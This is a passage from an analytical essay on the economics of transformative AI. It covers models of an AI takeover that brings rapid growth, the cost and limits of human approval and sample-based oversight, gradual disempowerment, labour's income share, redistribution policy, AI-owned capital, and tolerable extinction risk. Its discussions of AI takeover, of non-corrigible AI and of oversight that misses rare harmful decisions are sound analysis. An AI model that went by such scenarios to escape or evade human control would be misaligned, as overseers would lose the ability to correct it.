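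Growiec and Prettner stress that people decide orders of magnitude more slowly than machines. This delay matters less if the physical work is slow anyway. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, automated factories increase their number by 75% every two years. The next table adds a wait for human approval before each round of building.

| Wait for approval | Yearly growth | Size of an economy that does not wait, relative to this one, after 20 years |
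|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | The same |
| 3 months | 25% | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 19% | 6.5 times |
| 2 years | 14% | 16 times |
| 5 years | 8% | 54 times |

Even with a two-year wait, output would double every five years. In this example, all building stops while people deliberate. If they reviewed the next factories while machines built the current ones, growth might not slow at all.

People could also check a random sample of the AI's decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful decision, whether the AI makes a million decisions or a trillion. If only one in a million is harmful, the chance is 0.3%. Sampling can therefore find common faults but will probably miss rare ones, so people would have to approve potentially catastrophic decisions one by one. Sampling also works only if reviewers can recognise a harmful decision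 and the AI can't tell which decisions they will check. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Other AIs could do the checking, but then people would have to trust those AIs.

Human control can also fail because people decide badly under pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast, with human thought no faster than before. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. This is a reason to accept slower growth in order to keep control.

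### Faster growth under human direction

Growiec and Prettner expect TAI to raise growth even without a takeover, but their simulations use the historical growth rate of 1.75% for this case and so leave out the benefits of TAI. In the earlier table of probabilities, TAI without a takeover has a 70% chance in the row with p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.3.

The paper's formula allows for an intermediate path. When people remain essential, output depends on human thinking multiplied by technology, A. If AI helped researchers improve technology by 5% a year, the economy could grow by about 5% a year, even with a constant population. Over 50 years, output would rise 12-fold, compared with 2.4-fold at 1.75%. At 10% a year, it would rise almost 150-fold. Omitting such paths makes a takeover look better than it would if compared with the best safe alternative.

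In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes such a future. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Slow experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits would hold the copies back at first, but they would gradually find ways round many of these obstacles.

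In Amodei's "dream scenario", developing countries grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. This growth rate is at the bottom of Growiec and Prettner's range, but governments stay in charge. Amodei's precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after human planners pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports. These countries were catching up by adopting technology that existed elsewhere. Rich countries can't grow that way, so the precedent is weak evidence of how fast they could grow under human direction.

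Amodei thinks governments will not, and should not, hand their economic policy to an AI. For the longer run, he suggests several possibilities, including "a capitalist economy of AI systems" that would give people resources according to a judgement ultimately derived from human values. If people could not overrule that judgement, this would be a takeover by Growiec and Prettner's definition, though by many AIs instead of one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei is more worried, and calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to wield the power of such AI.

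The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades as firms and institutions adapted. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, those jobs would be the bottleneck. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will become better than people at every task, including supervision.

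### Would competition force a handover?

Even a small economic loss from human control could matter if rivals avoid it. In the factory example, an economy that waits a year for each approval ends up less than a sixth the size of its rival after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on firms, which could become uncompetitive if they insist on strict human oversight. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. People may stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which would leave fewer of them able to supervise it. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure is perhaps strongest in military uses, and that one country's restraint would fail if others did not join in.

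These are good reasons to expect a handover, but they do not show that growth requires one. A rule that bound every competitor would remove the disadvantage. Societies have also left useful technologies underused for decades. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight, which he thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back. These examples are weak evidence about AI, however, because countries that restricted those technologies did not risk being overpowered by countries that used them.

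A handover could become permanent even if people could still switch the AI off. Suppose an economy run by AI grows by 25% a year, and taking back control would return consumption to the level it would have reached with 1.75% growth. People would lose 69% of their consumption if they took back control after five years, and 99% after 20. An aligned AI might return control voluntarily if people valued having it, but people in the cornucopia model value only consumption, so the AI would have no reason to.

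### One AI or many?

Growiec and Prettner expect power to become concentrated because the best AI can copy itself onto all the hardware available to it. A small lead in intelligence could therefore grow as the leading AI acquired more computing power and improved itself.

This argument requires the lead to keep growing. If the second-best AI always reached the leader's level six months later, neither would necessarily come to dominate. But if two AIs started with equal numbers of machines, and one stock grew at 30% a year and the other at 29%, compounded continuously, the faster one would control 62% of the machines after 50 years. If the slower one grew at 25%, the faster one would control 92%. One AI could dominate sooner if self-improvement opened a much larger gap. Rivals may narrow the gap by stealing the leader's software, which is easy to copy. Copies of the same AI can also serve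 different owners with conflicting aims.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could spread economic power by letting small firms do work that once required whole departments, and that competition between AI models would limit the power of any one developer. Goldfarb expects access to spread quickly, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Even with wide access, people may not share control of AI, because millions can depend on a model that one company can change.

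Growiec and Prettner add that a lasting balance between several AIs would also be bad for human power. Several AIs could limit the damage if one had the wrong goal, but people might still be unable to overrule any of them. This future would also differ from cornucopia, in which a single objective guides the whole economy.

### Could one AI plan an economy?

The AI in the cornucopia scenario is a central planner, and economists have argued for a century about whether central planning can work. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that it could not, because without private ownership, machines and materials would have no market prices, so planners could not compare ways of using them. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses.

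Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no single mind could have the necessary information. Much of it is local, such as which lorry is half empty today, and some of it is know-how that people can't put into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that, on Hayek's account, such knowledge often changes too quickly for a central authority to use effectively.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data that a company can copy to its headquarters, and can process far more of that data than any person could. They give the example of Walmart, whose analysts can now use detailed sales data to learn things about customers that once only a local shopkeeper knew.

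Their model compares a business whose headquarters owns the local branches with one whose local managers own them. Suppose the local knowledge is available to headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which the value of a manager's extra effort increases when headquarters directs the branches together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever λ is greater than 1.6. If managers cannot pass on their knowledge, local ownership is better, because it gives them a stronger reason to invest effort.

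This model is about the incentives of human managers, and the cornucopia economy has no human managers. The question of whether the information can reach the planner still applies. Goldfarb points out that information can also flow the other way. Headquarters holds much of the know-how in areas such as marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a restaurant owner, who would then no longer need to belong to a restaurant chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about whole economies.

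Others disagree about how much of Hayek's argument survives. In a 2023 column, published in the Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, Daron Acemoglu noted that Hayek was concerned with knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics", so even a very powerful language model might not capture it. But he added that markets may no longer keep information dispersed when a few large companies lead the development of AI. Amodei suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system, in which small errors grow so quickly that even a vast increase in computing power barely improves predictions. Brynjolfsson replied to Amodei that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

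Experiments have not settled this question. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning by one centre with planning by several, but its test problem uses fixed recipes for turning inputs into outputs. It does not yet test how well each system discovers new information, which Hayek considered the main difficulty.

An AI could avoid part of the problem by putting a copy of itself in every factory. Each copy could act on local knowledge without sending all of it to the centre, and the copies could use prices to coordinate. Hayek's objection is much weaker against many local decision-makers with a shared goal than against a single planner that needs all the data. The AI would still have to learn what people want, and people often find that out only by choosing, so it would probably do better to give them an income and let them shop than to allocate goods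 directly. One AI could plausibly run a whole economy this way, but the economy would work much like a market.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The probability tree assigns no existential risk from AI to the branch without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control gradually, without any AI trying to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If machines did the work, the second reason would disappear. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence its laws.

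Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but have less and less say in what the economy does, while growth figures look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford necessities. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not by itself prevent either outcome, because every firm could have an obedient AI and still face pressure to remove people from its decisions.

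The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that influence depends on work. Pensioners have considerable political power although most have stopped working, but their states still need other people's labour, so they are not a good test of a world in which nobody's labour matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People who noticed the loss might slow that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that coordination would be hard, because companies that gained from AI would also influence governments and public opinion.

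Growiec and Prettner mention gradual disempowerment among the side effects of growth after a takeover. Their definition of takeover could also cover a slow handover, but their model requires a single starting date, t = 0, when control passes to AI. There may be no such date in Kulveit and colleagues' account, so people could pass the point of no return without noticing.

Governments have begun to treat the loss of control as a practical concern. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He proposed that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that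 independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain will seek an international agreement on these points, the "Manchester Compact", when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

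Burnham's principle would rule out the cornucopia scenario because nobody can overrule its AI, however benevolent it is. The principle would still allow AI to make most economic decisions as long as people could step in. An international agreement would reduce the competitive pressure that Growiec and Prettner describe if the leading AI powers joined. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people could keep the legal right to step in after losing the skills and bargaining power needed to use it.

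## Who would own the machines and receive the output?

The cornucopia model treats consumption as a single total, which the AI distributes. Nobody earns a wage or a dividend, so it makes no difference who owns the machines. Ownership would matter a great deal if markets still distributed income. That could happen if people automated the whole economy without losing control of it, or if an AI took over but left property rights in place.

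### Labour's share of income

Under Y = aK, all output comes from capital, and in a competitive market the owners of that capital receive it. The table extends the earlier example of two economies with the same people and machines, one fully automated and one partly automated. It assumes that employers pay workers what an extra unit of human thinking adds to output.

| Capital | Output, full automation | Total wages | Labour's share | Output, partial automation | Total wages | Labour's share |
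|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 13.9 | 42% | 18.2 | 8.3 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 16.2 | 8% | 35.7 | 31.9 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1,835 | 16.5 | 0.9% | 39.5 | 39.1 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 18,198 | 16.5 | 0.09% | 39.95 | 39.9 | 99.9% |

Under full automation, total wages level off while output keeps rising. Under partial automation, workers end up with almost all income because human thinking is the scarce input. Real investors would stop building machines long before capital earned so little, however, so labour's share would settle lower. In the last row, workers earn 2.4 times as much in the partly automated economy, although it produces only 1/455 as much. In the fully automated economy, transferring 0.13% of output to workers would close that gap, but somebody would have to arrange it.

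*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides income among physical capital, human thinking and AI software, and follows each share through three stages of automation.

| Stage | Physical capital | Human thinking | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI as a tool | A stable share | The rest | Falls to zero |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | A stable share | The rest | Falls to zero |
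| TAI does every essential task | Rises to 100% | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

AI software's long-run share of income is zero at every stage because software grows faster than the inputs it depends on. The scarce input is people at first, and machines after full automation. Software's share could rise sharply for a while before hardware becomes the constraint. In that case, inequality would temporarily exceed its long-run level, since very few people own AI companies. The framework does not model monopoly. A company with sole control of the best program could limit the number of copies and keep charging a high price for it.

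### What sets the price of human work

Workers can't earn more than it would cost to have machines do the same work. Restrepo (2025) derives this limit in *We Won't be Missed* for an economy where computers can do every job with enough computing power. If the compute needed to replace an accountant costs $30,000 a year, no firm will pay an accountant more than that. Workers who can do several tasks earn the most from the task that would take the most compute to replicate.

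Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so machines end up doing it, sometimes alongside people. Firms may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, but only because people do it for less than the compute would cost. Pay therefore will not necessarily rise, even in jobs that machines never take over.

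Labour's share of income falls because compute keeps growing and the number of brains does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's chips could perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, the chips have the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, in a world of 8 billion people. Once chips matched the combined capacity of all human brains, labour could receive at most half of all income. If compute then grew by 30% a year, that limit would fall to 1% in less than 18 years.

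### Why wages could rise before they fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with those that need the least. As it spreads, the economy can use its machines for more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes their pay down.

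The next table applies their formula to an economy with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. In this economy, a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

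The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks. By 91%, it has lost almost four fifths of its peak value, even though the remaining tasks still need people. There are then too many workers for those tasks, so some compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

Building more machines can delay the collapse in wages. To keep labour scarce, this economy needs more than 9 machines per worker when 90% of tasks are automated, and more than 99 when 99% are. No number is enough once machines can do every task. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages fall sharply, then recover once there are enough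 machines to make labour scarce again.

Restrepo is more optimistic, concluding that total wages after full automation are at least as high as before it. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. However, the proof starts from an economy with no compute. Likewise, the final wage in the table is no lower than the wage at 0% automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so their wages could fall a lot without contradicting the theorem. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also fails if workers in the zone need land or energy that the AI economy can outbid them for.

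The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If software is the limit, a breakthrough can suddenly cut pay across a whole occupation.

### A smaller share can still mean higher pay

Wages can grow if people and machines are imperfect substitutes. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages grow in proportion to the square root of output when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. If output rose a hundredfold, wages would rise tenfold, while labour's share of output would fall, for example, from 60% to 6%.

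Better robots can also reduce wages by drawing investment away from the tools that make people productive. In an example where tools have a weight of one third in human work, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

Some people may keep their jobs because customers want a human. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport and religious services as examples, and mention Korinek's conjecture that people will remain in demand as the final judges of whether AI follows human values. They also note that spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero, although engines replaced both long ago. But riding supports far fewer horses than farming and transport once did, so the comparison offers workers limited comfort.

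Restrepo suspects that machines could provide even the human touch. A patient might prefer an AI therapist that has the skill of a whole team of experts and is available at any hour. If so, the AI's cost would still limit a human therapist's pay. If some customers would not accept a machine at any price, that limit would not apply to those services, and pay could rise with their customers' incomes.

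### Who owns capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%.

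If all income came from capital and every kind of capital gained equally, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient to rise above 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in homes, which are of little use to an automated industry.

High inequality would not necessarily mean poverty. If output grew a hundredfold and income followed today's share ownership, the poorest half of Americans would receive 1% of the total, which is as much as the whole country earns now. But the 42% of Americans who owned no shares in 2022 would get nothing.

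Inequality could also keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that it tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital lowered returns and raised wages, just as hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them. Full automation would end that effect, so gaps like the one between the patient and impatient families described earlier could widen without limit. Small investors may also miss the best opportunities because private firms hold a growing share of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

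Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share reaches zero only under extreme assumptions. For it to reach zero, capital has to keep growing without limit, so its return must always cover wear, obsolescence and the reward savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each machine has to yield more than 33% of its cost every year, however many machines exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

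This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share must vanish, but it is equally a reason to doubt the fast growth in cornucopia. Under Albrecht's figures, an economy whose machines yielded only 33% would not grow at all. The exception is Trammell and Korinek's economy in which consumer goods need both people and machines. If the elasticity between the two is exactly 1, labour keeps a constant share despite fast growth.

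### Ways to share the income

Growiec and colleagues compare policies by their effect on inequality. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in the economy's machines. The other policies in the table raise money for a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone.

| Policy | Income inequality under full automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Ownership becomes concentrated again if people can sell their stakes |
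| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | Lower | Owners can evade it or invest abroad |
| Permits that firms must buy to build compute or robots | Lower | Governments have to monitor production closely |
| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | It misses income that owners reinvest |
| Tax on AI output, or "token tax" | Unchanged | Software's share of income falls to zero |

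Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes, because both draw on capital, whose share of income rises to 100%. Only basic capital changes who owns the machines. Its payments also grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income needs a rule that raises it. A fixed payment that starts at 20% of average income would fall to about 2% after ten years of 25% annual growth.

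In the short run, the token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital.

According to the paper, a basic income leaves inequality unchanged, apart from the effect of the taxes that finance it. This is true of the gap in dollars but not of the ratio between incomes. If two people with incomes of 10 and 90 each receive 50, the gap stays at 80, but the richer person now has 2.3 times as much as the poorer one instead of 9 times. Inequality also falls on the paper's own measure, which divides incomes by the average.

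### Should governments tax capital or consumption?

Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people decide how much to save, so their comparison does not show how each tax affects growth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, include saving and prefer consumption taxes for as long as people own the machines and spend the proceeds.

Revenue from taxes on work would shrink as labour's share of output fell. If a 1% rise in take-home pay makes people work 0.5% more, these taxes can raise at most 46% of output when labour receives 60% of it, and at most 1% when labour receives 1%.

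A capital tax makes saving less rewarding, but a constant consumption tax does not, because it takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later. The table shows the difference, using the earlier growth formula with a net return of 28%, θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3%. The owners start with 100 units of capital, and the tax revenue goes to people who own none.

| Tax | Growth | Revenue at the start | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
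|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of capital income | 12.9% | 5.6 | 20 | 142 | 3,600 |
| 50% of capital income | 7.3% | 14 | 29 | 88 | 550 |
| 80% of capital income | 1.7% | 22 | 27 | 35 | 53 |
| 100% on top of consumer prices | 16.7% | 5.7 | 30 | 366 | 23,600 |

People without capital would get more from a 50% capital tax than from a 20% one for the first 16 years, and less after that. The consumption tax initially raises about as much as the 20% capital tax, but more than six times as much after 50 years. Albrecht argues that during the transition, a capital tax reduces the number of machines, which lowers wages as long as machines still make workers more productive.

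The advantage of consumption taxes depends on the owners eventually spending their money. If a few owners already have all they want and reinvest the rest, a consumption tax raises very little. Owners who expect the rate to fall can also delay their spending. The tax also leaves the machines, and the power they bring, with the same owners. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital itself, even though it would slow growth. They also suggest higher taxes on large inheritances, which would probably reduce saving by less than a capital tax would, because people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending.

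*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that policymakers should not change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. This objection applies less to consumption taxes than to the other proposals. Korinek and Lockwood point out that consumption taxes have much the same effect as wage taxes in today's economy, so a country that relied on them more would lose little if labour's share of income did not fall.

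### Countries with little capital

Poor countries have been able to catch up because they have plenty of workers who become much more productive with better equipment. Suppose capital has a weight of one third in production, with an elasticity of 1 between capital and labour. A country with the same technology as a rich one but a tenth as much capital per person then produces 46% as much per person. An extra machine also adds 4.6 times as much output there, which attracts investors. Under Y = aK, the poorer country produces only 10% as much per person, and an extra machine adds the same output in both places.

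Trammell and Patel conclude that incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Minerals or oil would help some countries, but natural resources earn only a small share of world income. Foreigners also own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Foreign ownership can make a country look more equal while making it poorer. If foreign companies own the data centres and robots, the profits go abroad and residents all have similarly low incomes. A national system of basic capital would not help much, because there would be little domestic capital to share. Growiec and colleagues cite the view that full automation would require a global basic income.

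Taxing foreign owners would be difficult because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor makes all new investments in the other. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At 25%, that takes less than two years. Owners of automated factories would also have less reason to keep them near skilled workers. Countries could agree on a common tax, but a single country that stayed out might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest.

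### If AI owns the machines

AI systems could also own capital themselves, if people gave them legal rights or if they acted through human frontmen. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual economy" in which AI respects human property but invests for its own purposes. If AI started with 1% of all capital and increased it by 25% a year, while human-owned capital grew by 1.75%, AI would own half the total after about 22 years and 99% after about 45. People would not necessarily become poorer in absolute terms, but they would gain nothing from the faster growth. The two economies might also come into conflict over land and energy.

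Korinek and Lockwood ask how heavily a government should tax such an AI. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. If people discount the future at about 4% a year and θ = 1, the best tax is 4% of the AI's capital each year, including that year's growth. If 100 units of capital grow to 120 in a year, people receive 4.8 and the AI keeps 115.2. If θ = 2, the best rate is about 11%, because people want more of the benefit now.

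This assumes that the government can make the AI pay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, considers it implausible that human property rights would survive for long alongside far more capable AI, and expects AIs to end up with the capital if the law lets them own it. He thinks that if people did stay in control, a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort, so he considers the distribution of wealth among humans a minor problem compared with keeping control.

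In the cornucopia scenario, the AI could legally own every machine and people would still receive the output, because the AI's goal is for people to consume it. Korinek and Lockwood's model includes a similar case that requires no tax, in which a non-profit runs an aligned AI that spends nothing on goals of its own and pays people a constant fraction of its resources each year. If the AI's goals changed, owning shares in the machines would not protect anyone, since nobody could force the AI to pay a dividend.

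## How much is the scenario worth, and how much risk would it justify?

No matter who owns the machines, a takeover could bring either much faster growth or the end of humanity. Growiec and Prettner weigh these outcomes by comparing total welfare in two futures. In one, humans stay in control and growth is 1.75% a year. In the other, growth is perhaps 30% a year after a takeover, for as long as people survive.

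### Welfare with and without a takeover

The comparison starts from the utility of consumption at a single moment:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, so a person at subsistence has C = 1 and a utility of zero. Growiec and Prettner also set the utility of being dead to zero. When θ = 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm, ln C.

If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at the rate g, total welfare is

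W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀e^(gt)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

For θ above 1, this equals

W = [1/ρ − C₀^(1−θ) / (ρ + (θ − 1)g)] / (θ − 1)

For θ = 1, welfare equals (ln C₀)/ρ + g/ρ². Setting g = 1.75% gives welfare without a takeover, W₀, and setting g to the faster rate gives welfare in cornucopia, W_A.

When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). With θ = 1.5, utility is 2 − 2/√C, so the ceiling is 2. Utility is 1 at four times subsistence, 1.8 at a hundred times and 1.98 at ten thousand times. Each quadrupling of consumption halves the distance to the ceiling, so it adds less the richer people already are. With θ = 1 there is no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds 0.69.

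The value of cornucopia can be measured by the rise in consumption that would make the slower future equally good. With θ = 1.5, ρ = 3% and growth of 30%, people in the slower future would need 22 times as much consumption at every date. That is a huge gain in goods, but it can be a small gain in utility if utility is already close to its ceiling.

### The risk a planner would accept

Suppose that the takeover kills everyone at once with probability p and otherwise leads to cornucopia. Expected welfare is then (1 − p) · W_A, and a social planner would accept the gamble as long as p is below

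p* = 1 − W₀/W_A

The table gives this limit for a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. The last column covers a different gamble, in which AI brings the same growth but is certain to end humanity at a known date.

| θ | Rise in consumption that would match cornucopia | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest tolerable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No finite amount | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
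| 1 | 12,000-fold | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 22-fold | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 7-fold | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, so their central results are 0.28% and 196 years. (One passage of the paper misprints the first figure as 0.0028%, but its table and summary give 0.28%.) The two results are nearly equivalent because, at a discount rate of 3% and with nearly constant utility, everything that happens after year 196 makes up 0.28% of total welfare. The planner would give up that much for faster growth, either by accepting a 0.28% chance of losing everything now or by accepting the certain loss of everything after year 196.

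Growth has little effect on these limits when θ is 1.5. The tolerable risk is 0.11% if AI raises growth to 5% a year, and 0.30% if it raises growth to 40%. Even infinite consumption from the first day would justify a risk of only 0.36%.

The effect of patience depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the tolerable risk rises from 45% to 88% with θ = 1 (no ceiling), but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% with θ = 1.5 (a ceiling). Without a ceiling, the gap in utility between the two futures keeps widening, so a patient planner has more to gain. With a ceiling, people in the slower future eventually come close to the same utility, so faster growth only gets them there sooner, whereas extinction is permanent.

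The acceptable risk depends so heavily on θ that it matters who makes the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. A leader with θ = 1 would accept, on everyone's behalf, a risk 160 times as high as a leader with θ = 1.5 would.

### Risks that come later or keep growing

The planner would tolerate a 1.2% chance that the AI turns out to be non-corrigible and humanity dies out 50 years after the takeover, alongside a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. Because the planner discounts the future, the 1.2% limit is more than four times as high as it would be if extinction were immediate.

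The planner accepts far less risk when the danger grows with the economy. In the version described earlier, the yearly risk of extinction is ε · ln C, and with θ = 1 the planner accepts values of ε up to 0.00087. At the paper's starting level of consumption, that limit means a risk of about 0.9% in the first year, rising by 0.026 percentage points a year.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with θ = 1.5, the planner would never accept such a risk. This is slightly too strong, because faster growth always has some value in the model. Their formulas imply that the planner would accept an ε of up to about 0.000004, or a first-year risk of one in 23,000. Their numerical method was apparently too coarse to find this limit. In a milder version, the yearly risk rises towards a maximum instead of growing forever. The planner accepts a maximum of 1.7% a year with θ = 1, and about one in 11,000 with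 θ = 1.5.

Both versions assume that nobody can stop the AI once it has taken over. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can. AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use brings a fixed risk of extinction. The best policy is to keep using it as long as

growth rate / yearly risk > value of a year of life

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American estimates put it at about $250,000, which he divides by consumption of about $40,000 per person to get a value of 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 10, so society should use the AI until the value of life, on the right side, rises to 10. With θ = 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With θ = 2, the value of life rises much faster with consumption, so society should stop after four and a half years,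 with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all with either value of θ.

The same rule implies that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the gamble, because they gain more from extra consumption and a year of their life is worth fewer years of consumption.

### Why the tolerable risk is so close to zero

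The limit of 0.28% depends on how far above subsistence people already are. Growiec and Prettner say they start from today's consumption level, and their tables imply that C₀ is about 47,000. This is close to the average American's annual consumption in dollars, so the calculation in effect sets subsistence at one dollar a year. With θ = 1.5, people at that starting point already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so cornucopia can add at most the remaining 0.5%.

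The next table repeats the calculation with higher subsistence levels and leaves everything else the same.

| Subsistence level, dollars a year | Share of maximum utility at the start | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk, θ = 1.5 | Tolerable risk, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 432 | 0.28% | 45% |
| 100 | 95% | 41 | 2.8% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 12 | 9% | 68% |
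| 2,900 | 75% | 6 | 16% | 74% |

(The second and third columns use θ = 1.5.)

Nobody can live on a dollar a year, so $1,000 is a more plausible level. Using it raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 9%, and the planner would accept certain extinction 81 years after the takeover instead of 196.

The model gives subsistence the same utility as death, so choosing the subsistence level means deciding how poor someone has to be before life is no better than being dead. The paper's calculation values a year of life at 432 years of consumption, about 70 times Jones's American estimate. Matching that estimate requires a subsistence level of about $2,900, at which the tolerable risk is 16%.

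The American estimate is uncertain, and it is based on small risks to individuals. Many people think a 10% chance of human extinction is much worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even though each person's chance of dying is the same. Growiec and Prettner similarly point out that survivors of an ordinary disaster can have children, whereas extinction leaves no one to do so. Someone who gives extra weight to extinction would accept a risk of less than 16%. But that is an argument about ethics, whereas the 0.28% comes mostly from the dollar-a-year figure.

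### A safer way to grow

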